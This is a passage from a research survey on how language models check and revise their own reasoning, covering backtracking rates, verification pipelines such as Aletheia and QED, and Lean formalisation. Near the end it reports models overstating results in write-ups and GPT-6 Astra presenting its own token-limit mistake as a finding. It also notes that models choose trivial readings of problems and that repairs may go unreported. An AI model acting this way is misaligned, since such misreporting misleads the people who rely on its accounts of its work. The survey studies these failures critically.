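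The contradiction measure is less exact than its definition. The paper's example of an early unresolved contradiction comes from a mystery about a stolen book. The model treated a note in chapter 16 as proof against a character called Rusty and never reconsidered, although the culprit was Uncle Ezra. The model made an unsupported claim rather than two claims that cannot both be true. Salimi and colleagues reviewed samples of the judge's output but did not systematically measure its accuracy.

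Language models' labels can get even the direction of a trend wrong. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, some written before reinforcement learning and some after it. By the experts' labels, the estimated share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while another's showed a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%. The counts of rechecks and contradictions depend on such labels. Kang and colleagues' counts are less prone to this error because a program decided whether each candidate was right.

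Models differ greatly in how much backtracking they show. GPT-5.6-Luna backtracked in only 1 of 684 traces. In one trace, for a mystery about a stolen baseball base, the model named the culprit first and then listed the evidence against her. A trace written this way presents a case for a conclusion, and would contain no reversals even if the model had already considered and rejected other suspects.

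Another test in the benchmark tracked changes in the models' answers, without relying on a written trace. Models had to identify the group behind a cyberattack and received the evidence in four to six instalments, giving an answer after each. In 78.5% of 400 cases, they named the same group every time. Only 7 cases went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and 2 went the other way. The models were responding to new outside evidence, so this is not self-review, but it suggests that the first answer also tends to persist beyond mathematics. The researchers had switched off or minimised the models' reasoning for this test, and longer reasoning might have led to more revision.

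### Whether the written review changes the answer

A written correction might change the answer, or it might only report a change that the model has already made internally. The early-stopping experiments show that at least some of the text matters, since Qwen3-8B lost almost 4 points without the reflections after its first candidate answer. But these experiments remove the computation along with the words, so they cannot show that phrases such as "wait" are what helps. According to Kou and colleagues, earlier work found that suppressing these words reduces performance only slightly in models trained by reinforcement learning.

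Researchers can look for internal changes with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a model's internal activity as it processes text. Ye and colleagues' detector was a probe, and its partial success shows that internal activity can indicate that a step is wrong even in a model that has not learned to write corrections. For reasoning models, Kou and colleagues cite work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that turning points in the text occur where probes detect a shift in the model's belief. This suggests that some written reversals accompany a real change in belief, but it does not establish which comes first.

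Directly changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence of cause. Tsui did this in two small models, which then corrected more planted errors. Dang, Li and colleagues trained a model's hunches, which also changed how much it checked. Both experiments show that whether a model makes a correction can depend on something other than the quality of the preceding step.

A model can also repair an error silently. It might write "3 × 4 = 14" and then "20 − 12 = 8", using the correct product without noting the error. Silent repairs occurred in the word-sorting trace that Tyen and colleagues describe and with some of the planted errors in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. The one in the pen problem is an unresolved contradiction by Salimi and colleagues' definition, even though it leads to the right answer.

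It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary traces. A result from Kang and colleagues may be relevant: when they cut a trace at a candidate answer and had the model conclude, the final answer differed from that candidate in fewer than 0.5% of cases. If the corrected answer is often available in the model before it is written, stopping early should sometimes produce it. But this test had little chance of showing that, because the traces repeated the right answer many times and most candidates probably needed no correction.

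### What a reader can infer from the text

The word "wait" on its own is a weak sign of an error. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions, both correct and with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so for 47.1% of the faulty beginnings and 19.9% of the correct ones. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%.

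Suppose 10 of every 100 passages end in an error. After reinforcement learning, the model would write "wait" after about 7 of the 10 faulty passages and 23 of the 90 sound ones, so about 7 of the 30 passages followed by "wait" would end in an error.

| What follows the passage | Chance of an error, before reinforcement learning | Chance of an error, after it |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 21% | 24% |
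| No "wait" | 7% | 4% |

Even after training, about three in four of these interruptions would follow a sound passage. The absence of an interruption is stronger evidence that a passage is sound here than it would be in practice, because planted arithmetic slips are easier to catch than a model's own mistakes. A reader should expect no interruption when the model cannot recognise an error, such as a bad plan it would choose again. The rates also changed during this model's training, so a reader would have to measure them again for any other model.

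An admission that names the error is more useful than "wait" because the reader can check it. If a trace corrects 3 × 4 from 14 to 12, the reader can recompute the product and see whether the later steps use 12. The admission may be mistaken, since models also object to correct steps, and it may be incomplete if an earlier error caused the one it names. A trace with an admission is also no more likely to end in a right answer than one without, since backtracking is more common in traces that end in wrong answers.

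A reasoning trace that mentions no error may contain none, or it may contain one the model missed or corrected without noting the correction. It may also be a tidy account of a conclusion the model reached in another way. Readers often cannot tell from the text alone which of these happened.

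## Reports from systems that check their own work

Developers have also built self-review into working systems and reported the results. Most of these systems write mathematical proofs, which mathematicians can judge. The problems are much harder than those in most controlled experiments, but the reports seldom show how much of the success came from self-review.

### Five clean reviews in a row

In the prompting experiments, asking a model once to revise its answer often helped little. A longer procedure worked much better on olympiad problems, without the special training that DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier received. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, wrote a set of prompts and tried them with three general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, without web search, code or other tools. With each model, the pipeline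 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The pipeline has six steps:

1. The model writes a solution. If it cannot find a complete one, it should present only the partial results it can prove.
2. The model reviews and improves its solution.
3. In a verifier pass, the model checks the solution step by step and lists its faults in a bug report.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the bug report and deletes mistaken complaints.
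5. The model revises the solution, which goes back to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times. It gives up if serious faults keep appearing.

The verifier must classify each fault as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the argument. One example in the prompt is concluding that A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, which fails when A = 3, B = 2, C = 5 and D = 1. After finding a critical error, the verifier skips every step that relies on it but still checks independent parts, such as another case of the proof. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a proper argument. After finding a gap, the verifier assumes the step is true and checks the rest.

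Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and it almost always used them all in step 1. Step 2 gave it another 32,768, so some of the improvement may have come from more time to solve the problem rather than from review.

Huang and Yang took their baseline from MathArena, an independent evaluation project that had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best one for human grading. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. The pipeline's advantage is large, but the comparison does not control for computation. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" for each problem and do not give the total.

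MathArena also ran the pipeline itself, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a 2025 competition for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7%. This result is better evidence because the competition took place after Huang and Yang released their code, so they could not have adjusted the prompts to its problems.

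Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rate. In their experience, it seldom missed a critical error, and a few more runs would very likely catch one it did miss. More runs may catch errors the model misses by chance, but Han's analysis shows that they won't catch errors it consistently misses.

### Why Aletheia separates verification from generation

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that works on research problems. It has three parts, all of which use a Gemini model. A generator writes a solution, a verifier examines it, and a reviser corrects it. The cycle continues until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary prose. It can search the web, so its reviews may draw on outside information.

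The researchers separated verification from generation because the model could recognise flaws it had missed earlier if it was given suitable instructions and shown the finished solution without the reasoning behind it. They suggest the model may miss flaws at first because training encourages it to guess or bluff, or because a long reasoning trace makes a wrong solution look well supported. The second explanation fits the evidence that wrong drafts in the context bias later reasoning. But Song's small test found no clear difference between a single review in a fresh session and one in the original session, so the instructions may matter as much as the separation.

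Human experts gave Aletheia, working without tools, a score of 93% on 30 olympiad-level proof problems. It did better than Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system built on the same base model, even when Deep Think used more computation. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the problems and scored 96% on those.

On a set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems, but more than 82% of its answers were right. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers in exchange for greater accuracy, because experts have little time to check answers.

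### What experts found in the approved answers

The approved answers were much less reliable on open problems. In December 2025, the researchers ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in an online database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. It returned 212 potentially correct answers. Mathematicians graded 200 of them and could not give a clear verdict on the other 12.

| Experts' verdict | Answers | Share |
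|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier saved the mathematicians a great deal of work, because Aletheia returned no answer for 488 problems. But more than two-thirds of the answers they graded were false acceptances. That share is not the verifier's false acceptance rate, which also depends on how many flawed solutions it rejected.

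In the 50 answers to unintended questions, the mathematics was valid, but Aletheia had misinterpreted the problem, often in a way that made it trivial. Feng and colleagues say the model tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer. A verifier that accepts this interpretation can check every step and find no errors, as with the wrong plan in the pen problem.

Only four of the 13 remaining answers contained new solutions, and two of those solved only part of a problem. In four others, Aletheia rediscovered a published solution, and in five it found an existing solution in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include literature searches and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

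Aletheia did better in February 2026 with newer base models. The test, FirstProof, had ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia twice, with a different base model each time. Both runs answered the same six problems and no others. For each of the six, most of the experts consulted judged at least one answer correct, though on one problem the vote was only five to two.

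That result counts the better of two answers, and experts had to identify which was better. The first run got four of its six answers right, and the second got five. Aletheia also returned the other three answers as solutions, but one had a critical flaw, one was inadequate and one was based on a misreading of the question.

The researchers also gave Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem. This comparison favours Aletheia because it leaves out problems that Aletheia failed to solve.

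### Deciding how far to go back

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system for proving open problems. When one session both wrote and verified a proof, the model tended to accept its own argument. Separate calls to the same model removed the shared context, but the verifier still often missed subtle flaws. The researchers attribute this to reasoning tendencies that the prover and verifier share, which agrees with the controlled tests of models judging their own answers.

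In the final design, the verifier sees the problem and the proof but none of the prover's reasoning or earlier attempts. Its first stage compares the claim that the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word, and rejects any difference. This is meant to catch the kind of misreading that spoiled 50 of Aletheia's answers. The verifier also looks up each cited theorem to confirm that it exists and applies. The second stage checks the proof's individual steps, but only if the proof passes these earlier checks.

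The prover must also mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full. In earlier trials, models explained routine steps at length and glossed over the difficult ones with phrases such as "clearly".

Models also abandoned their plans too easily. At a difficult step, they would switch to a new strategy, and so never pursued any one of them far enough. For harder problems, QED therefore has one agent write a plan of intermediate claims and another write the proof. If the verifier rejects the proof, a third agent, the regulator, chooses among three responses:

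| Regulator's diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|
| The plan is sound, but the proof contains errors | Redo the proof with the same plan |
| The plan has gaps | Revise the plan, then write a new proof |
| The whole approach is wrong | Start again with a new plan |

This is a form of backtracking in which the diagnosis determines how much work the system discards. A clause-learning solver can calculate how far to jump back, but QED relies on a language model's judgement, so it may keep repairing a proof that can't be fixed or discard a good plan. Limits on the number of attempts at each level keep it from running forever.

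QED solved five of the 18 research projects that mathematicians supplied, for about 50 to 1,000 dollars each. The experts judged the solutions correct, original and nontrivial, and considered three of them comparable to work in established specialist journals. The system ran without mathematical hints, but in one project its first solution exploited conditions that were too weak, so the experts tightened the problem and QED solved the new version.

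An and colleagues tested parts of the design on two of the solved problems, both in probability. Ten single requests to GPT-5.5 Pro, five for each problem, produced no complete proof. QED also failed without its separate planning stage, producing manuscripts of at most 10 pages. With planning, it wrote the 20- and 15-page proofs that the experts accepted.

These tests support the use of explicit plans, but none of them ran the prover and verifier in the same context, so they do not show how much separating the two helped. The successes also do not show whether a second model helps, because each solved project used one model family for every role, even though QED can combine models from different companies.

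### What 17 correct proofs can establish

With GPT-5.5 as verifier, QED reviewed 214 proofs and accepted 17. Experts later accepted all 17, but that is too few cases to rule out a moderate error rate among the proofs QED accepts.

Suppose each accepted proof has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 17 are right is then (1 − p)¹⁷. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

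p = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16.

The record is therefore compatible with up to about 16% of accepted proofs being wrong.

The proofs are probably not independent, because many of them are related. QED's records list 13 problems solved with the planning stage, and ten of them come from one project on fluid equations. If the 17 proofs provided only as much information as five independent ones, the upper bound would be about 45%.

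An and colleagues call their result a false-positive rate of zero, but they calculate it over the 17 proofs QED accepted, not over the flawed proofs it checked. The chance that QED accepts a flawed proof depends on how many of the 197 rejected proofs were flawed, and the paper gives no expert verdicts on those. If nearly all were flawed, that chance could be far below 16%. A verifier can also avoid false acceptances by being too strict, and the record does not show how many good proofs QED rejected.

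Other systems have accepted flawed proofs even after many reviews. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Twelve rounds of checks, using two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, found no error. OSVerify then found one using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OSVerify, one agent divides a proof into parts and flags possible errors, and a second judges whether each is real.

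Liu worked on both the proof and OSVerify, and a single case may be unusual. But he also cites a larger test with the open model gpt-oss-120b, in which each method could reject at most 5% of valid solutions. On Pandit and colleagues' olympiad problems, OSVerify rejected 84.7% of invalid solutions, compared with 69.2% for a vote among 16 reviews and 54.4% for a single review. Changing how the model looks for errors can therefore help more than repeating the same review.

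### Passing a proof to Lean

In Ju, Gao and colleagues' *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), one agent, Rethlas, writes a prose proof and another instance reviews it. A second system, Archon, then translates the proof into the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. Together, the two systems solved a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. During the translation, Archon filled gaps in the prose proof and in the works it cited.

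Lean determines whether the formal proof establishes the formal statement. It rejects invalid steps however convincing the explanation, and it does not share the language model's tendency to miss certain errors. For a model that writes in prose, Lean provides external feedback that is much stronger than another verifier pass. Ju and colleagues explain that people then need to check only that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended meaning.

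Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Lean would accept a proof of Aletheia's easy misreading of an Erdős problem if that misreading were the formal statement. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes this risk as fairly low for conjectures about integer sequences, which mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. The risk is higher for objects whose meaning depends on a long chain of definitions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of formal problem statements, includes easier variants partly to test its definitions. If someone disproves a variant known to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong.

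Lean also does not settle whether the original prose proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The claim is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). Their prose proof instead used the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong. At x = 0, for instance, those factors give −1, while p(0) is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted the new proof, but the old one was still wrong.

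Larger projects contain similar mismatches. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a prose proof and a Lean version. In one lemma, the prose proof controls a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest result in Lean needs five, so it is weaker than the lemma. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof therefore does not check the prose lemma, though they do not claim the lemma is false.

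If a system repairs a proof while translating it and doesn't report the change, it may get credit for a sound prose argument when it really found a different one along the way. This is a problem for studying self-review, though it does no harm if the only question is whether the theorem is true. To measure such repairs, researchers would have to compare the prose proof with the translated one step by step.

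### Successes without a count of attempts

One correct proof shows that a system can solve a problem, however many attempts failed. To show how often the system succeeds, or how far a user should trust its next answer, a report must also include the failures. QED's five successes out of 18 and Aletheia's 700 attempts are therefore more informative than a list of solved problems. *Bolzano* (2026), which describes another system for research mathematics, likewise reports a total of 3,800 automated attempts. That system's proofs still need human assessment.

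The choice of problems also affects reported results. Aletheia's research papers grew out of successes in a wider testing effort in which it made no progress by itself on most problems. The researchers say such successes are rare. QED's projects came from a small group of experts, so its success rate may not hold for problems other mathematicians would choose.

Even a complete list of attempts may undercount errors if nobody has checked the results closely. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. According to Liu, about half were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, but that counts only manuscripts with errors found by then. Researchers used OSVerify to examine 11 of OpenAI's preprints and found a nontrivial mistake in every one.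 Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision.

A success also does not show what self-review contributed. A strong generator may have written a correct proof on the first attempt, or a second attempt may have worked without useful criticism. The reports on Huang and Yang's pipeline, Aletheia and QED give no repair or damage rates. To isolate the effect of review, researchers would need to run each system with and without it, on the same problems and with the same amount of computation.

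### Research and office work

Many tasks outside mathematics have no exact standard of correctness, which makes faults harder to define and find. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

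That preference affects the last step of self-review, when the model decides whether to keep a repair. A model that misjudges which of two versions is better may reject an improvement even after someone else has made it. Epoch's finding concerns a comparison with human work, so it does not show how often a model wrongly prefers its first draft to its own revision.

In an earlier round of the tests, GPT-6 Astra clearly failed to question a plan. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities. Rechecking the numbers would not be enough to find the error, because the count of failures could be accurate. A reviewer would also have to ask why the answers were missing.

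In another Epoch test, models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected claims they had not yet published, making 32 such corrections in total. Most of the agents' experiments trained or examined fairly small language models, so the agents could check results by running code. The corrections may therefore have come more from new test results than from rereading, and their number does not show how many false claims the agents left uncorrected.
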